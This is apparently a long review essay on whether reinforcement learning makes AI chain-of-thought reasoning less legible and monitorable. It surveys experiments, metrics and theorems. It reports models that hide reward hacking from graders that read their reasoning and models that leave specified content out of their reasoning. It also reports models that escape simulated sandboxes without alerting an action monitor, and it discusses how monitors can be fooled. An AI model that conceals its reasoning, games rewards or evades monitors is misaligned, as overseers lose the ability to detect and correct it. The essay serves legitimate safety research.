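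Rewarding what a grader likes can also make reasoning less informative while leaving it readable. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an experiment from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run, the grader could see the model's thoughts. Signs of reward hacking, or earning reward by cheating on the task, rose by 26 per cent over the run, while words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. In a similar run where the grader could not see the thoughts, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

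Redwood Research's reviewer worries about a rarer version of this. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one affected attempt in a thousand, and the grader marked those attempts down, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal. No general test of monitorability would detect the change. The reviewer puts the chance of something like this at about 3 per cent, and thinks imitation of earlier models and spillover from rewards for the final reply may well matter more than the accidental grading.

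### What would change each side's mind

nostalgebraist's sharpest objection is that Schoen's view seems to fit any observation. An illegible model confirms it, and a legible model must have had a hidden anchor. Schoen had cited R1's illegibility as evidence and then, when nostalgebraist replied that R1 was readable, pointed out that DeepSeek had trained it to be. And OpenAI's direct training on o3's reasoning seems to have made the text worse, so training on the text does not always act as an anchor.

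Schoen reasonably replies that supervised fine-tuning on o3's reasoning and a reinforcement learning reward for pleasant text are different interventions, so the failure of one is weak evidence about the other. The main problem with Schoen's view is that companies don't publish what they did to the reasoning, so Schoen doesn't count Gemini or Grok as evidence either way.

The rival view is hard to refute too. If legibility depends on messy details, those details can explain any single model, including o3. Schoen asked 1a3orn what observation would count against that position, and they did not agree on an answer.

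A large run with a published training record could refute Schoen. It would start from a model that had seen no polished chains of thought, reward only outcomes, and hide the reasoning from every grader. It would also have to leave out rewards for pleasant replies, since their effects could spill over into the reasoning and help keep it readable. If words such as "scoreboard" still meant the same things at the end of the run, semantic drift would not be the default at that scale. Evidence of drift would be harder to explain away if several such runs at different companies all started from readable text and drifted.

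A smaller experiment could separate the effect of the starting point from that of a hidden anchor. Researchers would train one copy of a model on readable examples of reasoning and another on odd ones, then add a slight reward for clarity in half of the runs from each copy. If Schoen is right, the readable copy will become less readable as training continues without the reward, whereas on nostalgebraist's view it could stay readable. Until someone runs this experiment at scale, the many readable models are better evidence that ordinary development supplies anchors than that language stays readable without them.

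### Monitorability during two large training runs

OpenAI's December 2025 study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, tested whether a monitor, usually GPT-5 Thinking, could work out a specific fact about a model's behaviour from the model's output. This is a more practical question than whether the reasoning reads like English. The researchers used three kinds of test.

1. In an intervention test, they changed the question, for example by adding a hint, and checked whether the monitor could tell that the hint had influenced the answer.
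2. In a process test, they used problems with only a few known solutions. A question about the speed of a muon, for instance, has three, and the monitor had to find one of them in the reasoning.
3. In an outcome test, they used situations where the behaviour was certain, such as a coding task so constrained that a model could pass only by cheating.

The score, g-mean², multiplies the share of true cases that the monitor catches by the share of other cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90 per cent and clears 80 per cent scores 0.72, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. Unlike accuracy, the score doesn't change just because a behaviour becomes more or less common during training.

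The researchers applied these tests to checkpoints from two large reinforcement learning runs, for early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On average, monitorability rose considerably at the start of both runs and then stayed roughly level, apart from a marked drop in the middle of the second. Monitorability mostly followed the length of the reasoning. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning does not meaningfully reduce monitorability at current scale, but stressed that they had studied only two runs. They still listed gradient noise, the random part of each update, as a possible cause of slow drift in the language.

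The result for o3 is striking because its vocabulary changed the most. If its odd words had hidden much important information, its score should have fallen, and the researchers note that this is how their tests account for such language.

However, the tests may have been forgiving in several ways. The monitor came from the same company as the models, and the researchers acknowledge that it may share the models' peculiarities. GPT-5 has some of o3's vocabulary, so it may interpret "watchers" more accurately than a human would. The monitor was also told which behaviour to look for, whereas someone investigating an unfamiliar model often doesn't know. Longer reasoning also gives a monitor more to work with, so the total score could rise even as each sentence becomes harder to follow.

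On three of the simpler intervention tests, o3's score fell over training. Two of these tests added hints to science and mathematics questions, and their scores probably fell because the model wrote less. The third tested whether a model would hide dangerous knowledge. Its intervention had almost stopped affecting the model's answers, so the score was mostly noise. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, later released a way to filter out such cases.

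The researchers also checked that their tests could detect deliberate damage to monitorability. They rewarded a model about the size of o4-mini for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its monitorability score dropped sharply, mainly because the model wrote much less. Later in the run, the length of its reasoning settled but the score kept falling, and some of its chains of thought consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel".

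Reasoning written in readable English can still score low on monitorability. On the tests that needed no tools, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning was less monitorable than that of any other model compared, including o3. A monitor that saw only Claude's actions and answers did relatively well, so these often contained information that was missing from its reasoning.

### A gain that depends on the training data

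Other studies have also found the early rise in monitorability. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) examined when it happens in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been trained on R1's reasoning. They trained copies of each on mathematics, code, science, instruction following or mixtures of these, rewarding only correct answers and format. In most tests, they added a hint to the question and used a separate Qwen model to check whether the reasoning revealed the hint's influence.

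The table shows changes in g-mean², averaged over both models on the science and code tests and some of the general ones.

| Training data | Best gain in steps 0 to 300 | Further gain in steps 300 to 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Everything except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
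| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The calculation exaggerates the contrast between the two periods. Xiong and colleagues compared the best early checkpoint with the starting model, so random variation alone would usually produce a gain. They then measured later progress from that inflated score, which makes the later progress look smaller. The differences between kinds of data are more informative, since every row has the same bias.

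Training on instructions helped even when it came last. The researchers trained models for 600 steps on everything else, then for 600 steps on instruction following. Qwen3-4B reached a peak score of 0.639, compared with 0.542 when trained on the mixture without instructions. The smaller model reached 0.566, compared with 0.420. The second stage also gave these models more training, which may explain part of the difference. Better instruction following alone was not associated with higher monitorability.

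Task scores generally rose through training, but their correlation with monitorability was positive in some subjects and negative in others. Science training made Qwen3-4B slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less monitorable on code. The smaller model's average monitorability score was lower after training on hard mathematics problems (0.21) than after training on easy ones (0.39).

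Xiong and colleagues link the gains to outputs becoming less varied. Checkpoints with more predictable outputs tended to be more monitorable, perhaps because the model had settled into a narrower set of reasoning patterns. Clipping had a similar effect in Spurious Rewards, where training strengthened whatever the model already tended to do. These two models already tended to reason readably, because both had learned from long written examples before the experiment. The same narrowing could preserve an odd vocabulary in a model that started with one.

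They also found a reason to doubt the gains in monitorability. Monitorability rose with attention from the answer to the question, and tended to fall with attention from the answer to the reasoning. A model could therefore score well by mentioning the hint in its reasoning and separately using it in its answer. To check, the researchers altered the end of the reasoning and observed whether the answer changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, the results agreed well with the original scores on most tasks. For the smaller model, they agreed on mathematics but less consistently elsewhere.

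Raising the limit on each attempt during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the average score from 0.36 to 0.29. OpenAI had found that longer reasoning was easier to monitor, but it was comparing how much models wrote when tested. A higher limit during training may leave room for redundant passages that outcome reward does not remove.

These results don't directly measure drift, because a monitor can detect a hint even in badly written prose. The runs were also short and the models small. But the study does rule out the simplest pessimistic claim, that training on outcomes steadily makes reasoning less useful to a reader from the start.

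### Restoring what the text has lost

If monitorability falls, developers may be able to recover some of it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the output that follows. The reward is based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

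For a question x, the model produces n chains of thought z₁ to zₙ, each with its own output. The reward for attempt i is

rᵢ = (1 / length of oᵢ) × [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) × Σ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

where oᵢ is the output and the sum runs over all n chains of thought. Suppose there are four attempts and the output is a single token. If that output has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain of thought and 0.1 after each of the other three, the average is 0.3 and the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If the output is equally likely whichever chain of thought comes before it, the reward is zero. No monitor takes part, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool.

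By itself, this reward would encourage a private code. A model choosing among answers A to D could write "weasel" before every A and "marrow" before every B, and its reasoning would predict its answers perfectly. Anwar and colleagues therefore penalize the model if a given chain of thought leads to different outputs than it did in the original model. In the original, "weasel" might have led to any of the four answers, so the penalty discourages the trained model from using it to signal A. The original model plays the same role as the frozen partner in Facebook's negotiation experiment. The reward also focuses on the least informative chains of thought, because a good average is not enough if the worst cases are opaque.

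In the first experiment, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to reason more briefly. A language model then scored the trained model's reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). The table gives the geometric mean of the two scores. The last column shows how much of the reduction in length remained after the new training.

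| Test | Before shortening | After shortening | After new training | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.79 | 3.48 | 3.66 | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.87 | 3.91 | 82.2% |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.63 | 3.68 | 72.5% |

The new training recovered 56 per cent of the loss on the science questions of GPQA, 42 per cent on the general questions of MMLU-Pro and 24 per cent on competition mathematics. Performance on MMLU-Pro and competition mathematics stayed the same or improved, so the model did not need its less informative style to get answers right.

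The second experiment started with a small Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and keep this out of its reasoning. A monitor reading the reasoning caught only 1.4 per cent of the cheating. After the new training it caught 37.4 per cent, while false alarms on honest solutions rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent. Without the penalty on changed meanings, the monitor caught 54.5 per cent of the cheating, but the false alarm rate was 20.1 per cent. When the training instead rewarded longer reasoning, to about the same length, the monitor caught only 3.9 per cent of the cheating. The method also improved undamaged models and a third model that had become less monitorable after training on synthetic documents.

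These results are encouraging on the problem of lost information, but they don't establish that the method would reverse semantic drift. Its fixed reader is the model as it was when the new training began. If "watchers" already meant the grader by then, the penalty would help preserve that meaning, and nothing in the reward would favor a plainer word. To restore human meanings, developers would have to use an earlier model as the reader, or add human text.

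### When the reasoning is not written down

The readability of a chain of thought matters less if the model does much of its reasoning without writing it down. In 2025 Korbak and colleagues were somewhat reassured that a transformer can carry out only a limited number of steps before it has to write something down, but that limit has been rising.

AISI tested models on mathematics problems that they had to answer without writing any working. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the results as the time a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model.

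In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models reason better without writing out their reasoning when they start from a pretrained model with lower perplexity, meaning one that predicts text better. Some architecture changes have the same effect. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

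In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. The post also cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times before writing the next word. Looping would let a model take more steps in sequence without writing them out. Safety researchers had already noticed that Astra seemed to reason less in visible text, as Constantin (2026) reported in September in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

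A model learns ordinary English from human text during pretraining, so a better-pretrained model should be less likely to use strange words. But better pretraining also lets the model solve more of a problem before it writes anything.

In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested models only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often they do this in ordinary use.

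The effect of reinforcement learning on models' ability to control their reasoning is unclear. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models controlled their reasoning poorly and that the ability declined quickly with more training after pretraining. By November, Pachocki and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning, and training on text from other models, can increase it. The results may differ because the two studies covered different models and training methods.

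Monitors can watch a model's actions instead of its reasoning, but this is also becoming less reliable. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (restricted computing environments) while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the escapes that Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The version tested lacked its usual safeguards, and it refused to try in 64 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

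*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from AISI, concludes that monitorability is weakening in some respects faster than the institute expected. Neither of the main causes that OpenAI and AISI describe requires a change in the model's language. A model that solves most of a problem internally can write three clear sentences and an answer, and those sentences would get full marks on a legibility test. A test of coverage would show that something was missing, but not what it was. An anchor that keeps words close to their human meanings has no effect on reasoning that the model never puts into words.

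## A controlled comparison on school mathematics, with three theorems

Outsiders can't settle the argument over o3 and Claude because they don't know what the companies rewarded. In October 2026 Sullivan and Koller published a comparison in which the rewards are known, using models small enough to train thirty times. Their paper also contains three theorems about language drift. They conclude that developers who want better models will have to accept less readable reasoning, and this conclusion depends mostly on the third theorem.

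### Drift as distance from human language

Sullivan and Koller imagine a distribution P that gives, for every problem x, the probability that a person would write a particular chain of thought z followed by an answer y. Nobody can compute P, but the theorems only require that it exists. They define the drift of a model π as

LD(π) = E[KL(P(z, y | x), π(z, y | x))]

where E averages over problems. Drift is large when the model gives a low probability to things that people would write.

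The KL penalty used in training is computed in the other direction, averaging over the model's own texts. Sullivan and Koller's version averages over human texts, so it grows when the model stops writing something that people write. SFT reduces a divergence of this second kind, so the model has to spread its probability over everything in the examples. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this pressure "mode-covering".

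Drift in this direction is an odd measure of readability. Suppose people write "so" half the time and "therefore" the other half, and a model writes "therefore" 99.9 per cent of the time. That habit adds 2.8 nats of drift. A second model writes exactly as people do in nine attempts out of ten and produces gibberish in the tenth. Its drift is only 0.1 nats, although only the second model would trouble a reader.

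Sullivan and Koller aptly compare their definition to the measure of forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues used. A model can forget many of the ways people express things and still write clearly in the ways it remembers.

### Outcome reward sets no limit

For the first theorem, Sullivan and Koller treat an RLVR run as any sequence of models in which the average reward never falls. They prove that for any starting model and any amount of drift, some such sequence reaches that amount.

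The proof invents a model π\* that responds to each problem with the chain of thought a person would be least likely to write, and then gives the right answer. It blends this with the starting model π₀:

πₙ = [1 / (n + 1)] × π₀ + [n / (n + 1)] × π\*

As n grows, the blend gives the right answer more often, so the reward rises. Nearly everything a person might write also becomes n + 1 times less likely than it was at the start, which adds about log(n + 1) to the drift. This is about 7 nats when n is a thousand and 14 when n is a million, and it grows without limit.

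This is a formal version of the weak claim, and Sullivan and Koller believe it is the first. It proves that badly drifted models with high rewards exist, but not that training produces them. The sequence in the proof contains only the starting model and the blend, with no updates in between. Policy-gradient training would have to reach the blend by sampling the least human-like text possible and being rewarded for it.

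The theorem also holds without strange language. If π\* always wrote the same textbook derivation, other human solutions would still become rarer and the drift would still grow without limit.

A KL penalty limits drift. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and the penalty has weight β, the optimal policy makes no text more than e^(1/β) times less likely than it was before training. Drift can therefore rise by at most 1/β nats, which is 10 nats when β is 0.1. The theorem covers training on reward alone, and the experiments used DAPO, which has no KL penalty.

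### Imitation sets a limit, possibly a very high one

The second theorem treats an SFT run as any sequence of models whose fit to the example texts never gets worse. These texts include chains of thought, so a model that stopped using their language would fit them less well. The proof splits drift into two parts. One is the distance between human language and the language of the examples, which training can't change. The other depends on how badly the model fits the examples, which is never worse than at the start of training, so drift has a finite upper bound.

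The ceiling can be enormous because its formula includes the largest ratio, over all possible texts, of a text's probability in human writing to its probability in the examples. If each word of a 100-word text is on average twice as likely in human writing, the largest ratio is at least 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular SFT run may drift further than a particular RLVR run.

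A model that stays close to its examples is also only as readable as they are. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on synthetic school mathematics. In one version they scrambled about a tenth of the example reasoning. The resulting model wrote no reasoning that passed an automatic check, but it solved 60.1 per cent of the hardest problems, compared with 58.0 per cent for a model trained on clean examples. Heavier scrambling lowered accuracy.

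### Does a limit on drift limit reward?

According to the third theorem, any limit on drift can be loosened enough to allow a higher reward. To earn the highest possible reward, a model must always give the answer most likely to be correct. Such a model has infinite drift because it never gives the other answers that people sometimes give. If we mix a little of it into the best model within some limit, the mixture earns a higher reward. The mixture must therefore exceed the limit, since no model within the limit earns more than the best one.

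The proof is sound, but it counts certainty about the answer as language drift. Imagine that people solve a problem 90 per cent of the time, and that a model writes exactly as they do except that it makes their mistakes less often. If it fails with probability f, its drift is

0.9 × log[0.9 / (1 − f)] + 0.1 × log(0.1 / f)

This is 0.14 nats when the model fails once in a hundred attempts and 1.1 nats when it fails once in a million, and it becomes infinite only when the model never fails. This model writes only sentences that a person would write, and at one failure in a million it has drifted less than the model that overused "therefore".

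Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their theorem can come entirely from the answers, but they argue that it still counts. On a problem that people usually get wrong, human reasoning leads to wrong answers, so a model that kept the same reasoning and gave the right answer would have to mean something different by it. That is true, but the model could also write a correct derivation that few people would have thought of. A mathematician might follow every line, but the ideas would still make the text improbable as human writing, so the definition cannot separate new ideas from new language.

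They suggest that the theorem may explain why the language reward for DeepSeek's R1 slightly lowered performance, though they have not yet tested the theorem experimentally. The theorem doesn't establish how much a given limit lowers the reward, and the reduction may be negligible.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, added a reward for reasoning from which another model could work out the answer. The reasoning became more informative, and accuracy stayed about the same. The reward was for complete reasoning rather than human-sounding language, but complete reasoning is much of what a monitor needs.

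### Thirty training runs

Sullivan and Koller used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with written human solutions. They chose three pretrained-only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Weak models suited the experiment because even easy problems would be hard and new to them. After searching for the best settings, they trained each model five times by SFT on the human solutions and five times by RLVR on the final answer alone, with a different random seed each time.

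They then tested how well other models could follow the reasoning, using a method adapted partly from Roytburg and colleagues. They cut each chain of thought at ten points, from the beginning to nine-tenths of the way through, and had three small chat models guess the answer from the text before the cut, without the question. For example, if the reasoning puts the notebooks at $12 and the pens at $4 and stops at "so her total is", a model can easily guess $16. A guess counted as correct if it matched the trained model's final answer, even if that answer was wrong.

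The last four rows of the table give the RLVR score minus the SFT score, so a negative number means the RLVR reasoning was harder to follow. These values are areas under a curve drawn across the ten cuts, so −0.24 does not mean 24 percentage points.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training, first answer | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Accuracy before training, last answer | 2% | 1% | 20% |
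| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after SFT | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility to chat models, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Legibility to chat models, matched accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Legibility to other runs, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| Legibility to other runs, matched accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

SFT made Llama and Gemma more accurate than RLVR did, and a model that is better at mathematics might also explain itself better, so Sullivan and Koller compared the models again at matched accuracy. For each Llama and Gemma seed, they used the SFT checkpoint closest in accuracy to the RLVR run. For Qwen, where RLVR did better, they used an earlier RLVR checkpoint. The gaps hardly changed, so accuracy does not explain them.

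Qwen's reasoning was about equally legible after either kind of training. The untrained models have two accuracy figures because, after answering a question, they made up another one and answered that too, and the reward depended on the last answer. Qwen's two figures add up to about 61 per cent, which is the share of problems it could already solve before training. About two-thirds of its improvement from 20 to 79 per cent therefore came from learning to stop after the first answer. Learning to stop accounts for roughly 30 per cent of Llama's improvement and 20 per cent of Gemma's, as both had more mathematics to learn.

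The models relied on what they wrote. Sullivan and Koller replaced each chain of thought with one of similar length from a different problem and measured how far the probability of the original answer fell. After RLVR, it fell by about 0.6 for Llama, 0.4 for Gemma and 0.9 for Qwen. One SFT checkpoint in Gemma's matched comparison was an exception, with a fall of only 0.05. Gemma's result at matched accuracy therefore depends partly on reasoning that the model hardly used.

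### Clumsy sentences and a backwards minus sign

Llama's drift was much milder than o3's. After RLVR, it wrote many sentences beginning "The number of" and often put brackets around single numbers. In one problem, Siobhan has 2 fewer jewels than Aaron, who has 25. The SFT model wrote 25 − 2 = 23, and the RLVR model wrote "2 - 25 = 23". Elsewhere the RLVR model turned "6 more than 38" into 6 + 38, so it seems to have copied the numbers in the order of the English phrase and used the minus sign to mean "fewer than". The answer was right, so the reward did not discourage the mistake.

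In another problem, a man adopts a dog and pays for grooming. The RLVR model called the $100 grooming fee "the cost of the dog", which Sullivan and Koller present as a change in what the words refer to. It could also be ordinary confusion in a weak model. Puduppully and colleagues found similar errors in models trained without reinforcement learning, on examples of valid reasoning only. On problems harder than those in training, 31.6 per cent of these models' correct answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of that reasoning was correct in form and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities.

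The comparison with SFT is a bigger problem. SFT taught the models to imitate clear human solutions, which may have made them more legible. Sullivan and Koller report no legibility scores for the untrained models, so a gap of −0.24 could mean that RLVR made Llama less legible, that SFT made it more legible, or both. Running the same test on the three starting models would answer this with little extra work.

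The test also depends on where the useful information comes in a text. In one example, Llama after RLVR restated the number of customers and how many of them bought one DVD before it began to calculate. Halfway through such a text, a reader has less useful information, however clear the sentences are. Roytburg and colleagues dealt with related problems when they compared twelve reasoning models. Their ranking stayed largely the same when they adjusted for length, with a correlation of 0.73 between the two versions, and it also held when they left out partial texts that already contained the answer. Sullivan and Koller report no such adjustments.

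Roytburg and colleagues also found that the reasoning of more accurate models tended to help weaker models less. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the twelve models but ranked eleventh on this measure. Strong models may skip steps that a weak reader needs, so even reasoning in flawless English can score low.

The readers were also very small, with between half a billion and about a billion parameters. Roytburg and colleagues found that small readers mostly agree with one another, so the choice of reader probably matters little. People might not agree with them, though, because most people can tell what "2 - 25 = 23" is supposed to mean, and a very small model may not interpret it correctly.

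### Runs that understood each other less

Sullivan and Koller repeated the test, with each run now read by the other four runs of the same model with the same kind of training. Llama and Gemma runs trained by RLVR understood one another less well than their SFT counterparts did. The researchers conclude that each run had drifted in its own direction, and warn that even a model trained on the same tasks may be a poor monitor of another's reasoning.

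This fits undirected drift better than selection for one shorthand. But the SFT runs had all imitated the same solutions, so we would expect them to read each other's text well. The gap between RLVR and SFT was also smaller for these readers than for the chat models in all four comparisons with Llama and Gemma. The RLVR runs may therefore have shared some habits, though the readers are too different for a firm conclusion.

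It would help to know how well the model from each run follows its own reasoning when it can't see the question. If it followed that reasoning much better than the models from other runs did, it would have something like a private dialect. If it did just as badly, the reasoning would simply be hard to follow.

Divergence between runs is also compatible with selection. Plain English could earn less reward than any of several shorthands, and chance could decide which one a run adopted. Similarly, some countries drive on the left and others on the right, and either rule is far better than none. The result counts against a single best code, but not against the strong claim in general.

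For Qwen, by contrast, outputs from different runs were far more mutually intelligible after RLVR than after SFT. This fits the idea that RLVR mostly strengthened patterns the starting model already had, since all five runs would have strengthened the same ones.

### Are new tasks to blame?

Sullivan and Koller propose that a model's language drifts as a by-product of finding new behaviour. If the model can already solve a kind of problem occasionally, training only has to make its good attempts more common, so it can stay close to its starting language, as Shenfeld and colleagues would expect. If the task is new, the model has to find new behaviour, and new ways of writing may come with it because nothing constrains the chain of thought.

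Chance alone gives no reason to expect more drift on harder problems. When one attempt in 64 succeeds, GRPO reinforces it about eight times as strongly as it would if half had succeeded, but it penalizes each failure an eighth as strongly. The probability of a word that has no effect on the result typically changes just as much in both cases. If novelty increases drift, it would have to do so in some other way, most likely through hitchhiking. Learning a new skill probably takes larger changes to the weights, and these can disturb the language too.

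The experiment only weakly supports this hypothesis. Qwen, the one model that avoided drift, was also larger and much better at mathematics from the start. The problems were hardest for Gemma, yet it showed a smaller gap than Llama. Sullivan and Koller explain that Gemma succeeded too rarely for training to change it much. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means a more novel task can either increase or reduce drift, which makes the hypothesis hard to test.

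The problems may not have been very new to Llama either. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen mathematics model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Llama's two accuracy figures add up to 8 per cent, which would mean about five successes in 64 attempts on an average problem. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) applies a stricter standard of novelty, using a family of synthetic problems that a model never fully solved in 128 attempts but always solved after reinforcement learning in stages. Comparing legibility scores before and after training on problems like these would be a much better test.

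Yu and colleagues measured reasoning before and after RLVR, on 40 kinds of puzzle with a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. They removed the answer from the reasoning and asked GPT-4o-mini to infer it from what remained, once with the question and once without. If both guesses agreed, the reasoning counted as sufficient on its own. Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks, but it reliably rose on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. On the hardest problems of a competition mathematics test, accuracy rose from 11 to 56 per cent and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

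The largest gains in accuracy didn't come with the largest losses in readability, which suggests that something other than learning new skills makes reasoning hard to follow. This isn't conclusive, because a large gain can also come from strengthening an existing skill. The reasoning tended to become uninformative where the model didn't need it. On tasks where the reasoning ended up neither sufficient for the answer nor important to it, models trained to answer directly did about as well. On one logic puzzle, a Llama model's entire chain of thought shrank to "reasoning process here", words it had copied from its instructions.

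The model's starting point also mattered. On eight tasks where the reasoning had become nearly useless, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on 64 worked examples from OpenAI's o3-mini and then repeated the RLVR. Sufficiency ended at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1, and accuracy was also higher. Training on outcome reward did not remove the clear reasoning that the model had learned from the examples.

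The best evidence that difficulty causes drift comes from *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), a study of models reasoning in languages other than English. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a Korean translation of GSM8K. After 2,000 steps, 94 per cent of the words in its reasoning on the GSM8K test were still Korean. When they added harder problems to the training, 14.5 per cent of the words were Korean and most of the rest were English.

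English worked better, so this change was not neutral drift. The model trained on the harder mixture also scored higher, though this may be partly because the harder problems taught it more mathematics. In a similar experiment in Ukrainian, a Llama model's accuracy jumped during the 150 steps in which it switched to English. A reward for staying in Ukrainian almost completely prevented the switch but slightly reduced accuracy. Harder problems can therefore change a model's language by making one way of writing more useful than another. In these experiments, the models switched to the language they had learned best in pretraining.
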